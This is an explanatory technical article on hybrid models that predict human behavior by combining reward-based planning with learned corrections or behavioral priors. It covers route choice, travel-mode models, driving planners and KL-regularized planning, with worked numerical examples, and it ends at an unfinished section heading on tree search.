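# Models of human behavior that combine reward-driven planning with a learned behavioral prior or correction

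## Why reward-based models predict people less well, and what a hybrid adds

A hybrid model of human behavior predicts what a person will do by combining an account of what the person wants with a pattern learned from records of what people did. Either can be used alone. Economists have long explained choices by the benefits people expect from them, and a neural network can learn to forecast the same choices without any account of benefits. The network usually forecasts better, but the account of wants offers a reason for the behavior and a way to work out what people would do if roads, prices or rules changed. Researchers build hybrids to get some of both advantages, and much of the difficulty is in finding out how much of each a hybrid provides.

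### Reward, planner and choice rule

In a reward-based model, a state s is the situation a person is in, such as a driver's position and destination. An action a is something the person can do in that state, such as turning left. The reward function scores states or actions by how much the modeler thinks the person wants them. For example, it might lower an action's score for time on the road and raise it for a pleasant view.

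Rewards alone do not settle what to do, since a quick first turn can lead into a jam. The model therefore needs a planner, the procedure that turns a reward and a model of the world into a score for each available action. That score is the action value Q(s,a), the expected reward from then on if the person takes action a in state s. Planners usually compute it by recursion:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

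Here r is the immediate reward, γ (at most 1) discounts later rewards, and V(s′) is the value of the next state, computed as a smoothed maximum over the values of the actions available there.

People do not always take the best action, so the model also needs a rule that converts values into probabilities. The usual rule is the Boltzmann policy, also called softmax or logit, in which an action with value Q(s,a) has probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). The parameter β sets how consistently the person picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, probability concentrates on the highest-value action. Only differences in value matter, so with β = 1, an action worth 0.7 more than another is about twice as likely.

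*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives two explanations for this rule. Economists assume that each option has a random extra benefit that the person sees but the analyst doesn't. Machine-learning researchers assume that the person gets a bonus for keeping their behavior varied. Kang proves that both assumptions lead to the same policy when their scales are matched, so we can't distinguish them from records of states and actions, and a low β doesn't necessarily mean that the person is careless.

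Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior. The modeler chooses a reward with adjustable parameters, runs the planner, compares the predicted actions with the recorded ones, and adjusts the parameters. The modeler repeats this until the recorded actions are as probable as possible under the model, which is the maximum-likelihood fit.

### Direct behavior models and how to score a prediction

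A direct behavior model predicts actions from situations, without a reward or a planner. Engineers also call it behavior cloning or an imitation policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the example of a driver to compare it with inverse reinforcement learning. Behavior cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the features of the whole trip that explain the turn.

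To compare the two, researchers set aside some actions, or some people, before fitting, and then check how much probability each model assigns to the held-out actions. The held-out loss is the average negative log probability of those actions, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Guessing evenly among four options gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.386 nats per choice.

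If one model's loss is d nats lower than another's, it gave the actions people actually took e^d times as much probability, on a geometric average. A difference of 0.1 nats means about 10% more probability, 0.69 nats means twice as much, and 5 nats means about 150 times as much.

The likelihood gap is the difference in held-out loss between a reward-based model and the best direct behavior model. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) measured one on 862 people who chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs. On held-out people, the paper's best conventional reward-learning model scored 60.6%, and a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from choice to choice, scored 68.3%. Each score is exp(−loss), so the gap is about 0.12 nats per choice. Over a block of 150 choices, the network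 therefore gives the whole sequence a probability roughly sixty million times higher than the reward-learning model does.

The direct model only approximates the best possible prediction from the same inputs. In this experiment, the network's lead grew as Eckstein and colleagues gave it more training data. The measured gap between the two models therefore tends to understate how much the reward-based model misses.

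Some papers report loss per action and others per route or per session, so these losses are not comparable. A model can also match more choices exactly and still have a higher loss. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) includes a reward with a separate adjustable number for every road segment. Its top-ranked route matched the driver's exactly in 49% of trips, against 46% for a simple linear reward, but its loss was 26.7 nats per route, against 3.9 for the linear reward. It gave almost no probability to many of the routes that drivers took, which raises the loss sharply.

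### A worked example with three routes

Suppose commuters can reach the same place by three routes that take 10, 15 and 20 minutes, and that 60%, 30% and 10% of them choose these routes, respectively. Let the reward be −w × minutes, so that w is the penalty per minute. Choosing a route is a single decision with no later rewards, so Q equals the reward. We can set β to 1 because the predicted choices depend only on the product of β and w.

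*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) explains that, for any reward that is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-likelihood is the observed total of each feature minus the total that the model predicts. The slope is zero at the maximum-likelihood w, so the model must reproduce the commuters' mean travel time of 12.5 minutes. If x = exp(−5w) is the factor by which five extra minutes shrink a route's probability, the predicted shares are in the proportion 1 : x : x². Matching the mean then requires 3x² + x − 1 = 0, which gives x = 0.434 and w = 0.167 per minute.

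| Route | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60% | 61.6% |
| 15 minutes | 30% | 26.8% |
| 20 minutes | 10% | 11.6% |

This fit has a loss of 0.901 nats, compared with 1.099 for guessing evenly among the three routes. A model that gave exactly the true shares would still have a loss of 0.898, because people differ in what they choose, and no model given only the three routes can do better. The gap of 0.003 nats is about a third of one percent in probability. With some 580 recorded trips, a standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would detect the misfit only about half the time.

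The gap exists because the reward is linear in minutes, so each extra five minutes must reduce a route's popularity by the same factor, 2.3 in this fit. Among the real commuters, popularity falls by a factor of 2 from the fast route to the middle one and by a factor of 3 from the middle route to the slow one, and no value of w produces both.

With real people, the gap in prediction loss can be several nats per action. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 6.85 nats per action for the better of two reward-based models of people building houses in Minecraft, and 1.89 for the best direct model.

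### Where the gap comes from

The middle route has about three percentage points more traffic than minutes alone predict. Perhaps it has a view or avoids a toll. Either would be a feature missing from the reward, which is the most familiar cause of a likelihood gap. In the Google Maps work, the researchers kept the planning method fixed and replaced a linear reward with one that combined a neural network with a separate term for each road segment. The loss per driving route fell from 3.93 to 2.88 nats, which means the richer reward gave the routes people drove almost three times the probability.

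In one case in Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers used the road. The model learned a large bonus for the gated segment, which fixed the prediction. The bonus compensated for an error in the map and didn't reflect a preference for driving through the gate.

The middle route might also be popular because commuters do not compare all the options as the planner assumes. A model that is wrong about how people plan can mispredict their choices even when its reward is right. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, the most accurate routes came from a planner that weighed alternative paths for the first ten steps and followed the best path after that. It beat a planner that weighed every path to the destination. The researchers guess that drivers do something similar, considering the near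 part of a trip carefully and approximating the rest. Board games offer cleaner evidence because everyone knows what counts as winning. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) summarizes work by Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, who trained networks on 82.8 million moves in four-in-a-row and used them to find systematic failures in a search-based model of human play.

The experiment by Eckstein and colleagues narrows down the fault further. Participants saw their points on the screen, so the modelers had little need to guess at the reward. The researchers first kept the structure of the conventional model but replaced its formulas with neural networks. Predictive accuracy barely changed, going from 60.6% to 60.8%. They then gave the networks a memory of earlier rewards and choices beyond the current action values, and accuracy rose to 68.3%, level with the unrestricted network.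 The conventional model's formulas were therefore about as good as its structure allowed, but it lacked a rich enough memory.

The remaining usual cause is habit. Some commuters take the middle route because they took it yesterday. Psychologists call the tendency to repeat an action regardless of its payoff perseveration, and the conventional model in this experiment already included a fixed bonus for whatever the person chose last. That bonus was too crude. People repeated the same choice for an average of 6.9 trials in a row, compared with 4.5 in simulations from the version with the conventional structure and flexible formulas. Road models have a similar weakness. As Tran and colleagues note, the planner assumes that the current state holds everything relevant to the next decision, and habitual plans violate that assumption.

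Good prediction from past choices is weak evidence that people act from habit and ignore reward, though, because past choices also reflect the rewards that prompted them. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated people who chose by reward alone, apart from random errors, and trained a language model to predict their choices. The model reached a loss of 0.475 nats without seeing the rewards, compared with 0.392 when it could see them and 1.386 for uniform guessing.

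Whatever the cause, the behavior a rigid model can't explain often gets absorbed into its fitted β. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) makes this point about a standard model of a two-option gambling task. The model had a loss of 0.543 nats, compared with 0.426 for the best network, and regular patterns that its few parameters couldn't capture could be mistaken for decision noise. An analyst who took the fitted noise literally would overstate how erratic people are.

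Reward-based models often predict people less well, but not always. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), a study of 24,470 taxi trips in Shanghai, found that a reward-based model predicted better than behavior cloning on every measure. The difference was largest for destinations absent from training when the models had 100 or 1,000 trips to learn from; with 10,000 trips, cloning roughly caught up. Built-in structure doesn't have to reduce accuracy either. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model from established principles of memory and learning, without a reward planner. It predicted held-out choices better than a comparable general-purpose neural network in all 62 studies they tested. A large gap in accuracy is therefore a reason to suspect the particular reward and planner before giving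 up on structured models.

### What a hybrid is for

When a reward-based model predicts people poorly, adding a learned component is a quicker way to improve its predictions than repairing the reward and planner by hand. The learned component can pick up habits, shortcuts and preferences missing from the reward without anyone having to identify them.

But a direct behavior model would do that too. A reward is still worth keeping because people can read it and reuse it. In the route example, w is the penalty for each minute of travel. If the reward also had a term for tolls, the ratio of w to the toll weight would give the price drivers put on a minute. The reward can also be reused when the routes change. Suppose a new bridge shortens the slowest route from 20 minutes to 12. With w still at 0.167, the reward model predicts new shares of 46.5%, 20.2% and 33.3%. A direct model that had learned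 only the three old shares would still predict 10% for the improved route. Google Maps relies on the same property at a much larger scale. It scores each road segment once and reuses the scores for every destination, whereas a learned policy would have to cover every pairing of position and destination.

These two aims can conflict. The forecast for the new bridge is only as good as w, and fitting for accuracy does little to keep w correct, because many different splits between the reward and the learned part fit the data equally well. A flexible learned part may improve today's predictions by explaining behavior that the reward should explain. The forecast for the bridge is then wrong even though the held-out loss was very low.

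Xie's simulations show that a model can predict choices well while barely responding to the rewards that drove them. After training, Xie replaced each simulated chooser's reward history with another chooser's, left the recorded choices unchanged, and compared how the predictions changed. The loss rose by 2.07 nats for the process that had generated the choices but only 0.19 nats for the language model, even though that model had come within 0.04 nats of the true process on the original data. At some settings, the networks also predicted better than a simple reward-learning model, but their choice probabilities responded less faithfully to the swap.

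The conflict can be avoided. Eckstein and colleagues' final hybrid matched the unrestricted network while keeping rewards and past actions in separate modules, whose outputs are added together before the choice. A reader can still inspect how the reward module responds to a payoff of 70 points, but its action values have a different meaning than in the conventional model, where they were running averages of past payoffs. In the hybrid, the latest payoff replaces the chosen option's old value, on a scale that shifts with the whole history of rewards.

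## Adding a learned correction to the planner's action scores

The simplest hybrid keeps the planner's action values and adds a learned number to each of them before the choice rule turns them into probabilities:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a) + f(s,a))

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and f(s,a) is the correction, which many papers call a residual. As with action values, only differences in f between actions in the same state matter. If f is 0.7 higher for one action than for another, the planner's odds of choosing the first over the second roughly double.

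In the three-route example, a correction of 0 for the fast route, +0.14 for the middle route and −0.12 for the slow one removes the misfit. The fit would produce the same three numbers regardless of why the middle route is more popular than its travel time predicts.

### Design choices

The modeler first has to decide what f can depend on. In the route example, f could assign a separate correction to each route, or it could be a function of travel time. Both versions fit the three shares perfectly, but their forecasts differ once the new bridge cuts the slow route to 12 minutes. A correction tied to the route still subtracts 0.12 from the route's score, which gives a forecast share of 29.7%. A correction based on travel time, interpolated between its values at 10 and 15 minutes, adds about 0.06, which gives 33.6%.

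A correction that depends only on the current state can represent stable preferences missing from the reward. Representing habits also requires the person's history as an input, and representing differences between people requires information about the person choosing. Each added input also gives f another way to explain behavior that the reward should explain. Xie's simulations showed that past choices are especially risky inputs. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, exclude nearly all of a participant's earlier answers from their network's inputs. They cite critics who argue that Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on many psychology experiments, learned shortcuts from such sequences of answers. In one experiment, they do include whether the participant is young or old as an input.

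The correction f can be fitted after the reward or together with it. Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, prefer to fit the reward first and then hold it fixed, because they worry that in joint training f would capture everything the reward could have explained. But if the fast roads are also the scenic ones, a time penalty fitted without f will include some of the pleasure of the view, and adding f later leaves that error in place. Joint fitting could in principle correct the penalty, but f might instead account for the effect of travel time itself. Ma and Seo (2025), in *Incorporating Graph Neural Networks into Route Choice Models*, compromise by starting from the reward-only estimates and then training both parts.

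Whichever order the modeler chooses, it makes sense to start f at zero. The model's first predictions are then exactly the planner's, and training changes them only where that improves the fit to the data. With a neural network, setting the last layer's weights to zero is usually enough. Random starting weights would arbitrarily distort the planner's scores, and training on a small dataset may not remove all the distortions.

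Finally, the modeler has to limit the size of f. The usual method adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the correction's squared weights or squared output. Stopping the training early has a similar effect. A stricter method puts a hard bound on the output. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) does this for a driving planner by passing the network's correction through the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by a constant. If f stays between −c and c, it can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most exp(2c), so a bound of 0.35 lets it roughly double the odds.

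Choosing the penalty's strength by held-out loss can give the best predictions but may leave the reward hard to interpret. Ma and Seo say the strength should depend on the purpose, with a strong penalty for a planner who wants to understand travelers and a weak penalty or none for someone forecasting traffic. They also advise tuning it again for each dataset.

### After planning or inside the reward

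In the formula above, the correction comes after planning, so it affects only the present choice. The modeler can instead add a correction g to the reward and let the planner work with the sum:

Q′(s,a) = r(s,a) + g(s,a) + γE[V′(s′)]

Because V′ is computed from Q′, a correction at a later state now feeds back into the value of every action that leads there.

Suppose drivers can take a motorway or enter the old town, where a second junction offers a main street and a riverside road. All three routes are equally long, so the planner (with β = 1 and no discounting) assigns a third of the traffic to each and predicts that 67% of drivers enter the old town. But 73% of drivers at the second junction take the riverside road. A correction of +1 for that road reproduces this share. If the modeler adds the correction after planning, the prediction for the first junction stays at 67%. If the modeler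 adds it to the reward, the planner includes it in the value of reaching the second junction, and the predicted share entering the old town rises to 79%.

Where the correction belongs depends on why drivers turn toward the river. Some enjoy the view and will enter the old town to reach it, so their bonus belongs in the reward. Others turn that way because the sign is easier to read. They didn't plan for it, so their correction belongs after the planner. Records from the second junction alone can't distinguish these cases, but records from the first can help.

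Training a correction inside the reward requires planning again at every step, because each step changes the planner's values. If the reward is finished before the correction is added, the planner computes its values only once.

### Residual models of travel choice

Transport researchers developed the additive form to predict whether people will drive, walk or take the bus. They call an option's score its utility. These models treat each trip as a single decision, so utility, reward and action value are the same, and it makes no difference whether the correction is added to the reward or the action value.

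Wang and colleagues combine the utility from an economic theory with the utility from a neural network:

v = (1 − δ)v_theory + δv_network

The first term corresponds to βQ and the second to f. The model is the theory alone when δ = 0 and an ordinary network when δ = 1. The paper tries three theories. The logit version scores each way of traveling by a weighted sum of its cost, its time and the traveler's characteristics. In prospect theory, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and exaggerate small probabilities. Hyperbolic discounting reduces a payment's value the longer it is delayed, with a further reduction for any payment that isn't immediate.

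The travel data were 8,418 answers to a 2017 survey in Singapore that asked people to choose among walking, the bus, ridesharing, driving and an autonomous vehicle. The other two datasets came from an earlier study in which people chose between two monetary options, and contained 6,335 answers about risk and 5,340 about timing. The table gives accuracy and loss on test data for a three-layer network and a theory fitted first.

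| Theory | Theory alone | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 50.6%, 1.254 nats | 55.8%, 2.861 nats | 57.0%, 1.237 nats (δ = 0.008) |
| Prospect theory | 69.2%, 0.602 nats | 88.3%, 0.353 nats | 89.2%, 0.343 nats (δ = 0.9) |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 56.7%, 0.684 nats | 71.2%, 0.909 nats | 77.6%, 0.437 nats (δ = 0.05) |

The hybrids were the most accurate in all three cases, but only the one for delayed payments beat the plain network by a wide margin. The travel results look less impressive by loss than by accuracy. The hybrid was more than six percentage points more accurate than logit, but its loss was only 0.017 nats lower. The plain network was also more accurate than logit, yet its loss was worse than the 1.609 nats from guessing evenly among five options. Wang and colleagues compared 26 values of δ on the test data, so the best scores are somewhat optimistic.

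They interpret a small best value of δ as a sign that the theory is nearly complete. By that standard, logit does well and prospect theory does badly. This interpretation is doubtful because a network can offset a small δ by producing larger outputs. For delayed payments, setting δ to 0.00001 cut the loss from 0.684 to 0.523 nats. A weight that small could have this effect only if the network's outputs were in the tens of thousands or more. In practice, δ affects how training proceeds but doesn't measure how much of the behavior the network explains.

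A better argument for keeping the theory is that it makes predictions more regular. Over part of the range, the plain network predicted that people would like the bus more as the fare rose. The hybrid predicted that they would generally like it less. When fares rose by 1%, predicted bus use fell by 0.58% under logit, 1.84% under the network and 0.94% under the hybrid. The hybrid still produced some strange responses, such as a 0.26% drop in walking after the same fare increase.

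Wang and colleagues then changed the inputs slightly to see how far accuracy would fall. Random changes made little difference to any of the models. Under adversarial changes, which used each model's own gradients to find damaging directions, the logit and hyperbolic hybrids lost less accuracy than the plain networks. The logit model alone became more accurate than its network once the changes exceeded about 0.03 on standardized inputs. The best prospect-theory hybrid, however, was about as fragile as the network alone. Prospect theory's weighting of probabilities becomes infinitely steep near zero, so tiny changes there can have large effects, and this hybrid was also mostly network.

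*ResLogit* (Wong and Farooq, 2019) adds a correction designed to address a different weakness of logit, which is that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the operator adds an identical blue bus. Logit predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, although the two buses should mostly split the existing bus riders.

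ResLogit handles this by letting each option's correction depend on the scores of the others. With one layer, the correction is

f = −ln(1 + exp(θV))

where V lists the options' scores and θ is a square matrix of learned weights, with a row and a column for each option. If all three scores are 1 and the only nonzero weights are a 1 from each bus to the other, both buses get a correction of −1.31 and the car gets −0.69. The car's share becomes 48%, and each bus gets 26%. Deeper versions repeat the step, with each layer subtracting a further term from the scores it receives. An earlier hybrid, L-MNL, instead gives the theory and the network separate input variables.

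Wong and Farooq tested ResLogit on 60,365 trips that people in Montreal recorded with a phone app in 2016. On the held-out 30% of trips, a 16-layer ResLogit predicted the mode of travel correctly 76.73% of the time, compared with 72.01% for logit. Plain neural networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers all had a lower held-out likelihood than logit, and the deeper ones trained erratically. ResLogit avoids this because its layers only add to the scores. The original scores still reach the output when a layer has learned nothing useful, and the training signal reaches the reward's weights without passing through every layer.

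The plain networks were weak baselines, though. Their layers had the same shape as ResLogit's, with one value for each of the seven ways of traveling and 49 weights between layers, and Wong and Farooq used no penalties to prevent overfitting. The experiment is evidence that adding a correction works better than stacking narrow layers, but it doesn't show whether ResLogit would beat a well-built direct behavior model.

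Adding the correction also changed the fitted reward. In logit, a longer trip made driving more attractive, with a weight of 0.354, but in ResLogit that weight was −0.113. The weight of trip time on walking went from 0.863 to −0.752. Wong and Farooq find several of the new signs more plausible, such as a small positive weight for driving on weekends. However, ResLogit computes f from V, so a change in distance alters both, and the weight on distance no longer gives its whole effect.

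ResLogit's training doesn't start exactly from logit either, because Wong and Farooq initialize θ as the identity matrix. This removes any influence between options, but it also replaces each score V with V − ln(1 + exp(V)). Two options with scores of 4 and 2 have odds of 7.4 to 1 under logit but only 1.1 to 1 after one such layer. A matrix of zeros would have given every option the same correction, −ln 2, which leaves the logit probabilities unchanged.

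Ma and Seo extended ResLogit to whole routes and put the correction inside the reward for each stretch of road. A constant in the correction no longer cancels when routes are compared, because a route with more stretches includes it more times. They therefore use −ln(½(1 + exp(θV))), which is zero when θ = 0, and start training from θ = 0.

The data covered 547,222 vehicle trips in Tokyo over five weekdays, on a network of 1,026 road links. With the reward alone, the model gave a driver's actual route an average probability of 0.526. Adding a correction that relates the options at each junction raised this to 0.756. Using a graph neural network instead, which also passes information between nearby roads, raised it to 0.761. The reward alone had 4 fitted parameters, the model with the junction correction had 7,158, and the model with the graph neural network had 77,569. The graph neural network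 therefore added about 70,000 parameters for a gain of half a percentage point over the junction correction.

The graph network helps more when the road network changes. In a small artificial example, Ma and Seo removed one road and specified how its traffic would spread over the three remaining routes. The reward-only model could only raise all three shares by the same percentage. With the junction-level correction, two of the shares still had to rise by the same percentage, while the graph network matched all three. But the graph network was fitted to data from both before and after the removal, so the example shows that it can represent this pattern, not that it could have forecast it.

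In Tokyo, the unpenalized corrections pushed the reward's weight on road speed from 0.087 to slightly below zero, which would mean that drivers were indifferent to fast roads or mildly disliked them. With a strong enough penalty, the weight became positive again, and the weight on travel time moved back toward its reward-only value. Predictions got worse as the penalty increased. Ma and Seo count the return toward the reward-only weights as better interpretability. It shows that the penalty restrained the correction, but the reward-only weights could themselves be wrong.

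Other successors extend ResLogit more narrowly. *Ordinal-ResLogit* (2022) adapts it to ordered answers, such as low, medium and high. *Evolutionary optimization for neural network-based discrete choice modeling* (Hasanzadeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to choose the network's settings. It reports better accuracy than both ResLogit and logit on three datasets.

### A rule-based driver with a learned correction

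Engineers can also correct the planner's output instead of its scores. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) did this in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* with a rule-based driving planner called PDM-Closed. The planner assumes that nearby vehicles will keep their current speed and generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane. It simulates each path for four seconds, scores it with what is in effect a hand-written reward for obeying traffic rules, making progress and riding comfortably, and follows the path with the best score.

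PDM-Hybrid adds a small network trained to shift the points along the chosen path toward where human drivers went. The network's inputs are that path, the centerline of the lane and the car's motion over the previous two seconds.

They tested the planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planned path matches the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. Its closed-loop score measures how safely and smoothly the planner drives when it controls the simulated car. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop scores below come from simulations in which other traffic reacts to the car.

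| Planner | Match to human path | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 42 | 92 |
| Network alone | 86 | 54 |
| Rules, with every point corrected | 87 | 58 |
| Rules, corrected only beyond 2 seconds | 84 | 92 |
| Rules, corrected only beyond 3 seconds | 72 | 92 |

The standard hybrid corrects only the points in each plan that are more than two seconds ahead. This doubled the score for matching human drivers but left the driving unchanged, because the simulator's steering and speed controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. When Dauner and colleagues extended the correction to those early points, the match to humans improved a little more, but the driving score fell sharply to 58. The network had a similar weakness when used alone. Each small error became part of the input to its next prediction, and in one scenario the car eventually left the road.

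The same danger applies to models of human behavior. Held-out loss measures one prediction at a time, in situations that people actually reached. A correction can have a low held-out loss and still produce unrealistic behavior when the model acts on its own predictions for many steps.

An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged the two kinds of score. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the benchmark team's account of the contest, concludes that hybrids appeared to be the most effective approach. But Dauner and colleagues, who built the winner, state that the learned part doesn't improve the driving.

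It doesn't add any maneuvers either, so PDM-Hybrid, like PDM-Closed, can't change lanes. In the comparison in *FlowDrive* (2025), PDM-Hybrid's closed-loop scores drop from about 92 on a standard set of scenarios to 66 or 76 on a harder one, depending on whether the other traffic reacts. A correction to action scores has a related limit, since it can reorder the planner's options but can't add new ones. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gets around this by giving control to a separately trained policy when every candidate from the rule-based planner scores zero. Even with these limits, *Mosaic* (2026) reports that hybrids of rules and learning remain the strongest planners on nuPlan, and that learned planners improve substantially when engineers add a rule-based component.

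### Imitating a rational model first, then learning from people

Another kind of hybrid has no separate f. The modeler first trains a network to behave like a rational agent and then continues training it on human behavior, a step called fine-tuning.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, tried this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They first trained an agent by having it play with copies of itself in many different kitchens, with soup deliveries as the reward, and then used its weights as the starting weights of a human model. The "human" was a program with parameters fitted to real players or set by hand to resemble them. It played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and they trained the model on half of this data.

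A randomly initialized network learned so little from these games that it delivered no soups in the five test kitchens. The network initialized from the trained agent did deliver soups, and its score came much closer to the simulated human's. The two networks still had almost the same held-out loss, because the simulated human waited on more than half of its turns and the randomly initialized network achieved a low loss largely by predicting too much waiting. Freezing all but the last layer during fine-tuning helped slightly, which suggests that much of what the agent had learned about the game also applied to the simulated human.

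Yang and colleagues also trained new agents to cooperate with each human model and then paired them with the simulated human. The agents trained with the fine-tuned models scored highest in almost every kitchen, though sometimes only by a little. The evaluation did not include real people, who might adapt to their partner.

Lake and colleagues did use human data, from four sets of experiments on learning concepts. They started with a Bayesian model, which lists hypotheses, gives each an initial plausibility and updates it as evidence arrives. The model has no reward, but like a planner, it solves a task rationally. They generated synthetic problems from the model, trained a 30-million-parameter network to solve them, and then fine-tuned the network on people's answers until its predictions on separate validation data stopped improving.

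In one experiment, people saw a few numbers produced by an unknown rule and judged which other numbers the rule would produce. After the first stage of training, the network's predictions correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's. After the second, its log-likelihood on held-out answers was −28,158 (closer to zero is better), compared with −31,333 for the Bayesian model and −31,465 for a network trained only on human data. The two-stage network also beat either stage alone in the other three experiments. Training only on human data did worst in all four, since each dataset was small for a network of that size.

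Much of the improvement in the number experiment did not require a neural network. The Bayesian model for that task is simple enough to fit directly, and Lake and colleagues tried a version in which both the plausibility of each hypothesis and the numbers it tends to produce could vary freely. This version needed 518,569 parameters, but it scored −28,737, achieving about four-fifths of the two-stage network's improvement.

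In the additive form, a modeler can set f to zero to recover the planner, or compare the sizes of f and βQ for a particular decision. If a road becomes faster, the modeler can recompute Q and keep f. Fine-tuning rules out these operations because it changes the same weights that held the imitation of the rational model, which leaves no f to remove and no reward to edit. If deliveries in the cooking game now had to be hot, the modeler would need to train a new agent and repeat the fine-tuning.

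Keeping a copy of the network from before fine-tuning recovers part of this. The difference between the two versions' log probabilities is a correction as the formula defines it, and the modeler can calculate it for any situation. It shows how fine-tuning changed the predictions but doesn't provide a way to plan for a new goal.

Lake and colleagues approximate each network's answers with a weighted mixture of a few hypotheses from the Bayesian model. Given the numbers 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigned a probability of 0.53 to multiples of 6 and 0.05 to even numbers. The mixture for the fine-tuned network put 0.46 on even numbers, which is closer to how people responded. Because the mixture includes only hypotheses from the original model, it may miss a rule that people use but the modeler never listed.

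## Planning that is pulled toward an imitation policy

Another kind of hybrid, unlike fine-tuning, keeps the reward separate from what the model learns from people. The modeler trains an imitation policy on human behavior and then runs a planner whose objective includes a penalty for departing from that policy. The imitation policy is the behavioral prior, π0, and the weight on the penalty is the anchor strength, λ.

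### Where the formula comes from

The penalty requires a measure of how far one set of action probabilities is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π0(a))

The sum is over the available actions, so the divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities when actions are drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. In the three-route example, the gap of 0.003 nats between the fitted model and the best possible one is the KL divergence between the true and predicted shares. The order of the two policies matters. KL(π‖π0) is infinite if π gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under π0, but giving zero probability to an action that is possible under π0 does not make it infinite.

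For a single decision, the planner looks for the π that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty:

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π‖π0)

To find it, define a candidate policy π\*(a) = π0(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = λ ln(π\*(a)/π0(a)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore

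π(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose there are three actions with values of 1, 0 and 0.5, and that people choose them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time.

| Policy | First action | Second action | Third action | Mean action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.35 |
| λ = 5 | 23% | 46% | 31% | 0.38 |
| λ = 0.5 | 53% | 18% | 29% | 0.68 |
| λ = 0.1 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.99 |

The policy is 0.003 nats from the prior at λ = 5 and 0.32 nats away at λ = 0.5, where the first action has become more likely than the second. Because λ has the same units as the reward, doubling every reward requires doubling λ to keep the predictions unchanged.

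We can also write the formula as π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/λ + ln π0(a)). For a single decision, this is the additive correction again, with β = 1/λ and f = ln π0. But a correction fitted after the reward only has to account for the behavior that planning doesn't explain, while an imitation policy is fitted to all of the behavior. Adding Q/λ to an imitation policy therefore partly counts the reward twice. If the imitation policy were already perfect, any change from adding Q/λ would make the predictions worse, even if the reward were correct.

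### The prior as an extra reward

When one decision leads to another, the planner maximizes the expected sum of r − λ KL(π‖π0) over all the steps. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, use this objective for robot control. Splitting the logarithm in the penalty gives two terms:

−λ KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) λ ln π0(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln π(a)

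The first term is the expected value of an extra reward, λ ln π0(a). The second is λ times the policy's entropy, the same bonus for varied behavior that produces the ordinary Boltzmann policy. Planning with a prior is therefore the same as entropy-regularized planning with the reward r + λ ln π0. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rearrangement in a proof.

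The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the extra reward acts as a penalty for unusual behavior. At λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.35 for an action that people take half the time and 2.3 for one that they take one time in a hundred.

This charge also affects earlier decisions, because the value of a state is now

V(s) = λ ln Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

Suppose a junction offers a shortcut with a value of 1 and a main road with a value of 0. With λ = 0.5 again, reaching the junction is worth almost 1 if 99% of drivers take the shortcut, but only 0.03 if 1% do. The planner gives little weight to a shortcut that people seldom use, so it doesn't route drivers toward it.

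The prior still behaves differently from a bonus. In the old-town example, the bonus for the riverside road drew more of the predicted traffic into the old town, but a prior that gives that road 73% has no such effect. All the routes are equally long and the prior's probabilities sum to one, so the second junction is worth exactly as much as the motorway, and the model predicts the same split at the first junction as the prior. If drivers enter the old town for the view, the prior can record that they do so, but the model will keep predicting this after someone builds a wall along the river that blocks the view.

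### Tree search with a human prior

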